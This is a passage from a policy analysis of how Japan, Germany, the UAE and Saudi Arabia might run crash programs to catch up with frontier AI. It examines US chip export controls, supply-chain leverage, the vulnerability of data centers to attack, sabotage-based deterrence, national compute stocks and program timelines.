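The rule also requires suppliers to get a license before sending chips to any data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or certain other countries. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A Blackwell chip scores about 40,000, so the limit is roughly 300 chips. A government that bought a data center company with a large Chinese customer might have to drop that customer before Nvidia could deliver more chips. The rule can require a new license even for chips already installed, if their use changes. So far, this power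 applies to computing for Chinese and similar customers, but it would be a precedent for controls on a state's own program.

A state that designed its own chips would still face these controls, because a factory has to make them. The November rule requires factories to get a license before handing over certain advanced chips, unless the US government recognizes the designer. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers based in Taiwan or in two groups of favored countries can qualify as "authorized", while others need individual approval. Germany and Japan are in the favored groups, but Saudi Arabia isn't.

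The US government could also allow sales but add conditions. When it opened the way for sales of some Nvidia chips to China in January 2026, it required that the sales not take foundry capacity away from American customers (Federal Register, 2026). It also capped shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States. The cap would hardly matter to a program that needed 300,000 chips, but the capacity condition could stop the program, since it would need foundry capacity that American companies have already reserved.

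Leicht thinks the US government might let the sales go ahead, because Nvidia wants more buyers and has influence with the administration, and because many American officials wouldn't believe the project could succeed. He expects them to have second thoughts once it begins to succeed. The danger of a cutoff is therefore greatest when the program is close to its goal.

The risk of a supply cutoff is a strong reason to take delivery of as many chips as possible early on. A cutoff would leave a program with no chips if it had only placed its order, but it wouldn't stop chips that already work. If 5–10 percent of those failed for good each year, a program with 300,000 would still have at least 240,000 after two years.

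### Conditions on Gulf sales

Gulf buyers already operate under American supervision. In July 2026, the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), moved the UAE into a favored country group that includes Germany and Japan. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) says the bureau based the move on the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its commitments to protect American technology.

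Even with its better status, the UAE can receive AI chips without a license only if the company receiving them and every end user are on a list of approved entities, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). A new state laboratory would therefore have to apply to the US government before it could use the chips, and the government could later remove it from the list. Saudi Arabia has no comparable list and needs licenses for its purchases. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for each of two companies, Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42, with conditions on security and reporting.

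Much of the computing power in the Gulf will also belong to American companies. Under terms that Reuters reported in May 2025, G42 would get only a fifth of the 500,000 chips a year planned for the UAE. At 100,000 a year, it would need three years to collect enough for a 300,000-chip program.

### The coercion shield

The United States can't make advanced chips alone either. Leicht proposes that the coalition use this dependence as a "coercion shield". If the US government stopped chip sales to the project, members would withhold lithography machines and raw materials, as well as memory chips if East Asian countries joined. He hopes that Nvidia, which needs these supplies, would then lobby for the sales to continue.

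He doesn't estimate how fast each measure would work. The table gives rough estimates, based on typical stocks and production times.

| What the supplier state withholds | When AI chip output falls | Who suffers first |
|---|---|---|
| New Dutch lithography machines | After 1–2 years | ASML, from lost sales |
| Parts and service for existing Dutch machines | After 2–5 months | TSMC, Samsung and Intel |
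| German mirrors and lasers for new machines | After 1.5–2.5 years | ASML and its German suppliers |
| Japanese chip materials | After 2–5 months | TSMC and other chipmakers |
| Japanese production equipment | After 1–2 years | Tokyo Electron and other toolmakers |
| Korean high-bandwidth memory | After 1–2 months | Samsung and SK Hynix, then Nvidia |

ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Withholding new machines would delay future fabs but leave existing fabs running. Withholding maintenance would work faster, because the machines need regular replacement parts and specialists to install them. ASML makes a key part, the light source, in San Diego, so the US government could within months stop it from finishing new machines by blocking the part's export.

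German companies supply key parts for ASML's machines. Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Trumpf makes the lasers that drive the light source. If they stopped deliveries, ASML would run out of parts first, and the shortage would reach chip production much later. Germany can therefore hardly block a program this way without Dutch consent, and Zeiss and Trumpf would immediately lose their main customer for these products.

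Japanese companies make most of the world's advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that fabs use to print circuits. These spoil within months, so fabs can't store years of supply. The Japanese company Ajinomoto makes nearly all the insulating film in high-end chip packages. Chipmakers would have some stock and some chips already in packaging, which accounts for the two to five months. Withholding production equipment would take longer to have an effect, because fabs already have the machines they need for current output.

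South Korea could act fastest, by stopping exports of high-bandwidth memory. Micron couldn't replace the supply from Samsung and SK Hynix. But memory is among South Korea's most important exports, so the Korean economy would suffer before Nvidia did. The US government could also tell American toolmakers to stop servicing Korean fabs. After it tightened export controls on China in October 2022, American suppliers began withdrawing staff from Chinese fabs within days.

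In almost every case, the crash program would suffer before the American AI developers did. The developers already have millions of chips, so a supply cutoff would only slow their growth, probably after about half a year. The program would lose deliveries on the first day, and its own measures would later reduce the supply of the chips it wanted to buy. Investors would react long before the developers slowed, though, and a fall in Nvidia's share price might influence the US government before any factory stopped.

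A threat of this kind can work. In October 2025, China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic and military products need. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed to a truce that suspended a new US rule extending its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. Japan had less success in July 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of photoresists and two other chip materials to South Korea. Korean chipmakers kept producing by using their stocks and finding other suppliers. South Korea then spent heavily on making such materials itself.

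China's leverage was more credible because one government controlled it and didn't depend on American protection. Leicht's core coalition doesn't include Japan or South Korea, so the only way it could apply pressure quickly would be to withhold maintenance for ASML's machines.

### Pressure through security guarantees

Japan and South Korea need American protection, and that kind of dependence has stopped sensitive programs before. In the 1970s, South Korea wanted to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium for a bomb. The US government warned that the purchase would endanger the whole relationship, and South Korea gave up the plan in 1976.

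Of the countries considered here, Japan is the most exposed to American pressure. It relies on American forces and nuclear weapons for protection against China and North Korea, and no other ally could replace them. In the 1980s, Japan wanted to develop its own fighter jet, but under American pressure it agreed to build one based on the F-16, partly because it couldn't make a suitable engine. The United States would need its Japanese bases to defend Taiwan, so it has good reason not to carry out a threat to withdraw. But even a hint of withdrawal could weaken deterrence in the region.

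Germany also depends on American troops and nuclear weapons, but it has more alternatives. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and the EU is a large enough market to retaliate economically. European governments have defeated American export controls before. In June 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany backed their companies, and Reagan lifted the controls that November. But European firms already had the American designs they needed for the pipeline, whereas a German AI program would need new chips every year.

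The Gulf monarchies would feel pressure fastest. They have no American nuclear guarantee like Japan's or Germany's, but during the war with Iran they have depended on American interceptors to shoot down missiles and drones. A delay in resupply could matter within days. American officials can also link protection directly to technology. G42 removed Chinese hardware and sold its Chinese investments under American pressure before it received its large chip deals.

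The Gulf states have bases and money that the United States wants, so they could probably bargain for more chips. But a secret attempt to build a competitor to OpenAI would risk their chips and their air defense.

### Attacks on data centers

The war has shown how vulnerable the data centers themselves are. Amazon said that drones directly struck two of its data centers in the UAE on March 1, 2026, and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. Iran's military later threatened Stargate UAE, the large AI data center near Abu Dhabi.

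A training cluster is harder to protect than an ordinary cloud service. Cloud companies keep copies of data at several sites and can move customers between them, but the largest training run needs thousands of chips in one place. At Leicht's price per chip, a site with 75,000 chips would cost about $7 billion. An attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars and could stop the chips by destroying the cooling units or transformers outside.

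Engineers can limit the loss from an attack by saving the model's weights in another city or country several times a day. The program would then keep nearly all its progress but have nowhere to continue training. Replacing a first 100-megawatt building could take 8–12 months even under emergency rules, and longer if the attack also destroyed the chips. Building in western Saudi Arabia would give air defenses more time to react, but Iran's missiles can reach that far.

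Germany and Japan are within range of Russian, Chinese or North Korean missiles, but an attack on either could start a war with the United States, which would be a very large risk to take to delay an AI program. An untraceable cyberattack or act of arson would be a more realistic danger.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on such attacks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Schmidt used to run Google. Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The first state to control it might be able to dominate every other state, so rivals would have reason to stop that state before it succeeded.

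Other states could start by spying on the project and quietly corrupting its training runs, then attack power stations or cooling systems with malware, and finally bomb the data centers. If every major power knows this, none should risk an open race for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear which actions would provoke which response, and to build data centers away from cities.

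Critics doubt that states could apply the theory safely. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questions whether a government could know when a rival was close enough to justify an attack, and warns that an attack might start a war without ending the project. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that better algorithms can produce large gains without any visible change in a country's data centers. Supporters can reply that a threat doesn't have to be certain to make leaders cautious, but uncertainty about a rival's progress can also lead a state to attack a harmless project.

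The theory is about superpowers and applies poorly to a latecomer. The leading states would have little reason to bomb a program meant to match last year's frontier, at least while they keep advancing themselves. If such a program did alarm them, deterrence would hardly be mutual, because a country like Saudi Arabia couldn't threaten American or Chinese data centers in return.

Nuclear history has more examples of attacks on weaker states than of mutual restraint. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Iraq responded by starting a larger, secret program to enrich uranium. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them within months.

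A delay of a few months would do more harm to an AI program whose goal is parity. At the frontier's recent pace, losing six months would add 7 points to the gap on Epoch's index, about as much as the starting gap. A saboteur with access to the training data or the programs that grade the model's answers could make a run fail in ways that look like ordinary mistakes, without damaging any hardware. Background checks would make this harder, but carefully vetting 500 researchers, many of them from abroad, could take as long as recruiting them.

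## What Japan, Germany and the Gulf monarchies could use at once

If the US government stopped chip deliveries on the first day of a state's crash program, the state would have to use the chips already on its territory. Japan, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia all have some, and each has a national AI program that a crash program could absorb.

Researchers compare such stocks in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. The world had more than 15 million of them in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and Epoch AI attributes about 1.7 million to OpenAI alone. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000. It is the largest running AI machine in which any of the four governments is known to have a share.

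### Which chips count

Published national compute totals can be very wrong. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives the UAE 23.1 million H100 equivalents, 1.5 times as many as the whole world had. It also lists 6.4 gigawatts of power capacity for the country, most of it presumably planned. Even if all that capacity existed and powered Blackwell chips, it would support only 5–6 million H100 equivalents.

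Spending totals need similar care. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects, the UAE and Japan account for nearly two thirds of all disclosed investment. But the index counts announced roadmaps, signed contracts and money already spent together, because its sources often don't separate them.

Who owns the chips matters as much as where they are. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that people often use these machines remotely, so a cluster's location doesn't determine who benefits from it. A government could seize foreign-owned chips, but probably only once and with serious consequences. It can count only on chips owned by the state or by domestic companies, and even those nearly always come from Nvidia.

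### Japan

Japan's largest publicly known AI clusters belong to SoftBank Corp., the telecommunications arm of SoftBank Group. In July 2025, SoftBank (2025) reported having over 10,000 Nvidia chips with a combined peak speed of 13.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. More than 4,000 of them are Blackwell chips in a single cluster, CHIE-4. That December, the company switched on a second Blackwell system with 1,224 chips and room for over 4,000 (SoftBank, 2025).

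CHIE-4 ranked first in Japan and fifth in the world on a benchmark for AI supercomputers in November 2025, according to SoftBank (2025). The ranking overstates CHIE-4's standing because entry is voluntary and the big American AI companies mostly don't enter their machines. xAI's Colossus had 100,000 H100 chips a year earlier.

At 35 percent utilization, CHIE-4 would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than GPT-4's training took. All of SoftBank's known chips together would perform 4.6 × 10²⁵, but they are in separate systems and couldn't easily work on one training run.

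The government has its own machine, ABCI 3.0, at the national research institute AIST. Its 6,128 H200 chips, which calculate as fast as H100s but have more memory, would add 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The government could redirect them with little more than an instruction to the institute. Redirecting SoftBank's chips would take some negotiation, because the company rents them to customers (SoftBank, 2026). The economy ministry has some influence over how the chips are used, since it certified SoftBank's computing platform under the economic security law of 2022.

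It is unclear how many other AI chips Japan has. Xpert.Digital, a marketing site, projects about one gigawatt of AI data centers there in 2026, enough for over 340,000 Blackwell chips. Yet SoftBank expected its second system, with just over 4,000 chips drawing about 12 megawatts, to be one of the largest in Japan. If the gigawatt exists, most of it must be in foreign clouds, small sites and buildings still being filled with chips. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *MHI and SAKURA internet to form Strategic Alliance* (2026) says much of Japan's AI processing runs on cloud platforms operated overseas.

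SoftBank is converting a former Sharp display factory in Sakai, near Osaka, into a data center with about 150 megawatts of power capacity. It is also building one in Tomakomai, on Hokkaido. That site should open with 50 megawatts and could grow to 300.

SoftBank Group's biggest projects, however, are abroad. Mynavi News' *ソフトバンクG、決算で米欧のAIデータセンター開発計画を説明 OpenAIと最長20年契約* (2026) reports that SoftBank is building a data center in Texas with 753 megawatts of IT power and preparing one in Ohio with eight gigawatts, both for OpenAI. The Texas site alone could run about 360,000 Blackwell chips, more than the smaller program's 300,000. SoftBank supplies the buildings and power while the tenant brings the chips, so a Japanese crash program would get nothing from these sites except perhaps some experienced project managers.

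### Noetra and Japan's models

The state program funds Noetra, a company backed by 44 firms and organizations, led by Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. The economy ministry selected it on June 30, 2026, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, puts the support at up to 1 trillion yen over five years, with 387 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) in the first year and the rest dependent on progress.

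Noetra plans to install about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. yam News' *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) reports that the government will pay for the chips, which will go to Sakai. A Rubin chip peaks at about 4 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so the cluster would perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, 12 times as much as CHIE-4.

NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) gives April 2027 as the start of construction for Japan's most important AI cluster and June 2028 as the start of operation. Until then, Noetra will use the clusters of Japanese providers. A crash program in December 2026 would therefore start with the same SoftBank and AIST machines that Noetra is likely to be using.

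Noetra's aims also differ from those of a crash program. It plans to build a reasoning model first, then one that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and one that models the physical world well enough for use in robots by fiscal 2030. Many of its engineers are on loan from member companies, AIST and the AI company Preferred Networks. In a crisis, the government could give them a new goal fairly easily, and people from several competing teams would already be working together.

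SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions has built Sarashina mini, a model with 70 billion weights, and planned to launch it commercially by March 2026, according to SB Intuitions' *SoftBank Corp. to Build the World's Largest AI Computing Infrastructure* (2025). Outside testers have published little about the model. If SB Intuitions trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the training used about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4's.

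A shortage of chips doesn't seem to fully explain why Japan has built nothing larger. According to CNAS, Korea's SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights, on 1,024 to 1,536 H200 chips in about 73 days. Because the model uses only 33 billion weights for any one token, the training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which CHIE-4 could do in a week.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup, will try something similar. Its existing Namazu model builds on models from Meta and DeepSeek, according to Realtid's *Japans drag mot USA och Kina*. The company planned to begin pretraining its first model from scratch, Sawara Small, in December 2026 and to publish the weights in spring 2027. A version with several hundred billion weights may follow, according to HeadTopics' *Sakana AIが独自大規模言語モデル開発へ「Sawara」事前学習開始*.

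Many Japanese developers have chosen to adapt foreign models. In GENIAC, a government support program, four of the ten companies that built on an existing model chose a Chinese one, according to HeadTopics' *経産省、国産AI開発へ5年で1兆円超支援へ 海外依存脱却狙う*. Those companies could adapt a fallback model to Japanese.

### Germany

Germany has the best single machine of the four countries. JUPITER, at the Jülich research center west of Cologne, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to EuroHPC JU (2025), the EU's supercomputing body. A GH200 combines an ordinary processor with a chip of the H100's generation, which peaks at 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 90 days, or 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, JUPITER would therefore perform

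24,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is three times the compute used to train GPT-4, about an eighth of the estimate for Grok 4, and nearly equal to the speculative estimate for GPT-5. The 35 percent utilization is a guess for a machine designed partly for simulations. HotHardware's *Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER Goes Live With 24,000 NVIDIA Chips* puts the machine's power draw at 11 megawatts, less than half a kilowatt per chip, which suggests that the chips usually run below full power.

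Training a model as good as GPT-5 would be useful practice but little more, because the open-weight models of late 2026 are already better. In the first weeks, JUPITER would be more useful for adapting and running one of those models. It could run about 1,000 copies of Kimi K3, at 24 chips per copy. That would give ministries and hospitals a working service, though JUPITER is not designed to serve millions of users.

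The German government doesn't own JUPITER outright. EuroHPC procured it with the federal research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, according to slides from a seminar at RIKEN (2025), a Japanese research institute. The EU paid about half the cost, and researchers across Europe have a claim to computing time. Germany could take over the whole machine in a day because it is on German soil, but that would break an agreement with the partners it might want in a coalition. With half of JUPITER, the 90-day run would take 180 days.

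Germany's largest known commercial cluster is Deutsche Telekom's in Munich, which opened in February 2026. Telekom announced up to 10,000 Nvidia chips for it, including some smaller chips for graphics and simulation. The site draws 12 megawatts, according to TelecomTV's *DT pumps €250m into AI factory expansion*, so it can run at most about 4,800 B200 chips. Those would perform 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

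Deutsche Telekom's *AI demand rises* (2026) says the cluster increased Germany's AI computing capacity by 50 percent. For that to be true, the company's figure for Germany's capacity without the cluster can't include much besides JUPITER, and it presumably leaves out the American cloud providers' data centers in Frankfurt.

The German state owns more than a quarter of Telekom, including shares held by its development bank, so it could probably get the Munich chips without going to court. But the cluster was full within seven months, so customers such as Siemens and Daimler Truck would lose their capacity if the state took the chips. Telekom is now adding newer Blackwell chips and expanding the site to 20 megawatts.

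Larger German sites are further off. Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is building a 200-megawatt data center in Lübbenau, south of Berlin, and expects to finish the first part at the end of 2027. Telekom hasn't decided whether to bid for one of the EU's gigafactories with more than 100 megawatts. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, on the OECD's AI policy site, forecast that five gigafactories would deliver over 100,000 chips each by 2027. As of December 2026, the EU is still collecting bids, and the deadline for medium-sized gigafactories is in February.

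Germany's national model project, Soofi (short for Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models), trains its model on Telekom's Munich cluster, according to IT-Administrator's *Ausgebucht*. The economics ministry started it with about €20 million, while Japan has promised Noetra more than 250 times as much. Soofi has no independent score near the frontier. Aleph Alpha, once the country's best-known developer of language models, now belongs to the Canadian company Cohere, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*. Germany would therefore enter a crash program with a good cluster and plenty of researchers, but no obvious company to lead the work.

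### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE will soon have more AI chips on its territory than it can use for its own purposes. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, according to Sovereign Fields' *Global AI Sovereignty Intelligence Map*, though it is unclear how much is running. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists plans for five gigawatts in the country.

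Two hundred megawatts would run 70,000–80,000 Blackwell chips, almost exactly the number needed for a 90-day training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But to use those chips for its own model, a government would have to take them from OpenAI, the company it was trying to catch up with.

Microsoft also has a large stock of chips in the UAE. In November 2025 it said it had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, and had American licenses to ship the equivalent of another 60,400. Together these equal about 26,000 H100s, slightly more than JUPITER has.

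The Abu Dhabi government's own cluster is much smaller. CNAS lists a "Sovereign AI Cloud" with more than 4,000 Blackwell chips, which could perform 2.4–2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The emirate's Department of Government Enablement owns it, but Oracle operates it, so a crash program would still require American staff to cooperate or local engineers to take over.

CNAS gives the project's budget as $3.54 billion. That is almost $900,000 per chip, so most of the money must be for things other than chips. Sovereign Fields gives the same sum as the value of Stargate UAE, which suggests that one of the two sources attached it to the wrong project.

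Abu Dhabi's model builders are more impressive than its cluster. In September 2023, the state-funded Technology Innovation Institute published Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion weights that was briefly the best open-weight model in the world. It scored 68.7 on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, ahead of Meta's Llama 2-70B at 67.4. The institute trained it on chips rented from Amazon, using 3.5 trillion tokens and about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Its later models have been much smaller.

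The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, has since become the more ambitious developer. In September 2025, it presented K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and compared it with much larger models. Researchers at ETH Zurich retested it and concluded that its makers had overstated the results, partly because its training data contained some of the test problems. The university then trained K2-V2, a model with 70 billion weights, from scratch.

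CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that every from-scratch model in its index lags far behind the frontier and about two thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights. A UAE crash program would do better to start from a downloaded model than from Falcon or K2. The teams that built Falcon and K2 are still valuable because they have taken models through the whole development process several times.

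*The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens) credits the UAE's progress to state coordination, long-term planning and sovereign capital. All three would help in a crash program, but none would get around the American conditions on the chips. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the experience of the UAE and India that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries.

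### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has announced almost as much data-center capacity as the UAE but has less in operation. Its national AI company, Humain, is supposed to build everything from data centers to Arabic models. Europe 2031 lists three planned Saudi sites of 1.5, 1 and 1 gigawatts. Humain's partnership with Nvidia has a smaller target of 500 megawatts over five years, according to Usetech's *Sovereign AI Index*.

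Humain planned to open its first sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, in early 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each. It has American approval for 35,000 chips, which would fill about one of the sites. Those chips could perform 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, 3.7 times as much as JUPITER, but it is unclear how many have arrived. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority is also installing 5,000 Blackwell chips with Nvidia, according to Sovereign Fields.

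The largest Saudi training machine that is certainly running is Shaheen III, which belongs to KAUST, a state university. It has about 2,800 of the same chips as JUPITER and would perform 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, about a third of GPT-4's training compute.

Saudi Arabia also has about 19,000 chips from the American company Groq in Dammam, which run finished models very fast but can't in practice train new ones. Each chip has only 230 megabytes of memory, so all of them together could hold three copies of Kimi K3. They would still be useful for running smaller open models as part of a fallback.

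Humain's Arabic models are built on Llama 2, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*. A Saudi program could replace that base with a far better one on its first afternoon. Humain's work on Arabic data would carry over, but that work gives engineers little practice in large-scale pretraining.

### What each state lacks most

All four countries are short of chips. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take between almost two years and 16 years on the largest domestic cluster, depending on the country. If the chips arrived, different constraints would delay the programs.

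Japan has money, industrial partners and sites with power on the way, but few engineers who have managed a very large training run. Saudi Arabia has an even more basic shortage of people and would have to hire almost all of a laboratory's staff from abroad. Germany has the researchers but is not close to completing a site with enough electricity for 75,000 chips. The UAE has nearly everything it needs, provided that the US government lets it use what is there.

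| | Japan | Germany | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest running cluster under state or domestic ownership | 4,000+ Blackwell (SoftBank) | 24,000 GH200 (JUPITER, shared with the EU) | 4,000+ Blackwell (Abu Dhabi government, operated by Oracle) | 2,800 GH200 (KAUST) |
| Its training compute in 90 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.4–2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chips in foreign hands | American clouds, number unclear | American clouds, number unclear | Microsoft's (up to 26,000 H100 equivalents) and Stargate UAE's | Groq's 19,000, for running models only |
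| Power on the way | 150 MW in Sakai, 50–300 MW in Tomakomai | 200 MW in Lübbenau, 8 MW more in Munich | 1 GW at Stargate UAE | 500 MW planned with Nvidia |
| Home-built models | Sarashina mini | Soofi | Falcon 180B, K2-V2 | Humain's Arabic models, based on Llama 2 |
| State program | Noetra, up to $6.2 billion | Soofi, about €20 million at the start | G42 and two state-funded research institutions | Humain |
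| Scarcest input besides chips | Engineers with experience of very large runs | Electricity at a single site | Freedom from US control | Researchers |

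## How long a crash program would take

A crash program can prepare data centers, order chips and recruit researchers at the same time, but it can't begin a large training run until it has all three. Counted from the crisis that prompts the program, the total time is

decision + the longest of (power, chips, team) + training and post-training.

In project planning, the critical path is the chain of steps that sets the finishing date. Suppose that, counting from the decision, the chips take 18 months to arrive, the data center takes 13 months to build and the team takes 12 months to assemble. The training run then starts in month 18. If the government pays the builders extra to finish in ten months, the run starts no sooner, and the building stands empty for eight months instead of five. Paying extra to get the chips in 12 months instead of 18 saves only five months, because the program then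 has to wait for the building.

Chips can also arrive before there is power to run them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that buyers may have to fix delivery dates in advance, so a late power connection could leave the chips in a warehouse. For 75,000 chips, about $7 billion of equipment would lose value every month it sat there.

A crash program that needs several inputs at once is also more likely to be delayed. If power, chips and the team each have an independent 80 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all three do is 51 percent. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of how states build up AI power, argues that rival states may choose to expand different inputs because some take much longer to expand than others.

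The time needed to decide on a crash program is the hardest part to estimate. Ward-Jackson and McBride expect paralysis if governments haven't agreed on a trigger beforehand. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) write that the EU's reliance on consensus slows its response to geopolitical crises. This is a reason to consider single states as well as coalitions.

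### Published estimates

Leicht's timetable, the most explicit for middle powers, has a first model arriving within months of the first data centers opening and perhaps a frontier model two years after launch. He thinks progress would be "much slower" without American chips and coding agents, but doesn't say by how much.

Those two years would be tight under the formula. A large chip order would probably take more than a year to arrive, and training and post-training would take at least several months after that. The coalition would have to do most of its early work on rented chips and public supercomputers, as Leicht proposes, and then catch up with the leaders almost as soon as its own clusters started running.

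Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a determined state can always build last year's model but can't keep pace with the leaders. Better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. But the leaders reinvest more every year, and they have accumulated know-how that money alone can't buy. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability.

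The growing number of large models supports the first half of their claim. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Most of them will presumably come from American and Chinese companies, but a compute level that only one model had reached would become fairly common in two years.

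Estimates of the chips needed have risen just as quickly. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* said a European laboratory would probably need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, or 400,000 Blackwell chips, to compete with leading companies by 2026. Leicht estimates 3 million for the following four years.

Germany's program shows how fast a state moves without a crisis. SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is spending €125 million on a competition to create European frontier laboratories. It started funding ten teams in July 2026 and will choose up to three winners in the fall of 2028, each of which should then be ready to raise €1 billion. Each team can receive at most €26.5 million from SPRIND, enough to rent roughly 350 Blackwell chips for two years at March 2026 prices. At Leicht's prices, €1 billion would buy about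 12,000 chips and the data centers to house them. Each winner would therefore begin scaling up almost two years from now with slightly more computing power than JUPITER has today.

An American state project gives an upper bound on what money and political will could achieve. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) assumed that the US government would pool private computing power and spend about the same share of GDP as NASA received at the peak of Apollo, some $244 billion a year. They estimated that the project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years earlier than the existing trend implies. Pooling the chips with little other help would gain about one year.

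That run would use the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, more than a thousand times what JUPITER has. A state outside the frontier has no such stock to pool. Berg and Ho also point out that some steps, such as tests on smaller models, have to happen one after another. They think this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort than expected. There seems to be no comparable estimate for a Chinese state project.

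### Inputs for Germany, Japan and the UAE

None of these estimates covers a single middle power, so the timetables below are original calculations based on the lead time for each input. The table gives these lead times in months, except in the last row, and assumes that governments use emergency rules.

| Input | Germany | Japan | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and funding | 2–6 | 2–6 | 0–1 |
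| Team | 6–12 | 9–15 | 9–15 |
| 75,000 imported chips | 13–24 | 13–24 | 9–18 |
| Data center for those chips | 10–15 | 8–18 | 12–28 |
| Post-training, failed starts and testing | 4–10 | 4–10 | 4–10 |
| Largest domestic cluster, FLOP per month | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 × 10²⁵ |

The estimate of two months for a German decision is close to the 67 days between the announcement of the Wilhelmshaven gas terminal and the start of work there. Six months allows time for a new law and a budget dispute. The estimates for Japan and the UAE include more time for recruiting because those countries have fewer engineers who have managed large training runs.

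The chip figures apply only if the US government allows the sale. Germany and Japan would then receive their chips some time in 2028, while the UAE's G42 could collect 75,000 in nine months from its share of planned imports. The Japanese power estimate is for the former display factory in Sakai, which is somewhat too small for 75,000 chips. Using 50,000 would lengthen the run by six weeks at most. The upper figure for the UAE adds a six-month delay to Carnegie's 22 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that delay for a short war with Iran and a year for a long one.

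The range for the last stage is four to ten months. The Tülu 3 team took four months for post-training, and xAI took ten months to get from its Colossus cluster to Grok 4.

The calculation also needs an estimate of how much compute the starting frontier requires. Negele and colleagues put the growth of training compute at about fivefold a year and that of algorithmic efficiency at about threefold. Together, these make training 15 times as effective each year, while the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on Epoch's index. A starting gap of 5 to 8 points therefore corresponds to a factor of

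15^(5/14) to 15^(8/14), or 2.6 to 4.7.

Matching the frontier at the program's start would take about 1–5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods of December 2026. This estimate assumes that training the best open-weight models took between 4 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a guess. The compute required falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, as long as the new methods reach the program.

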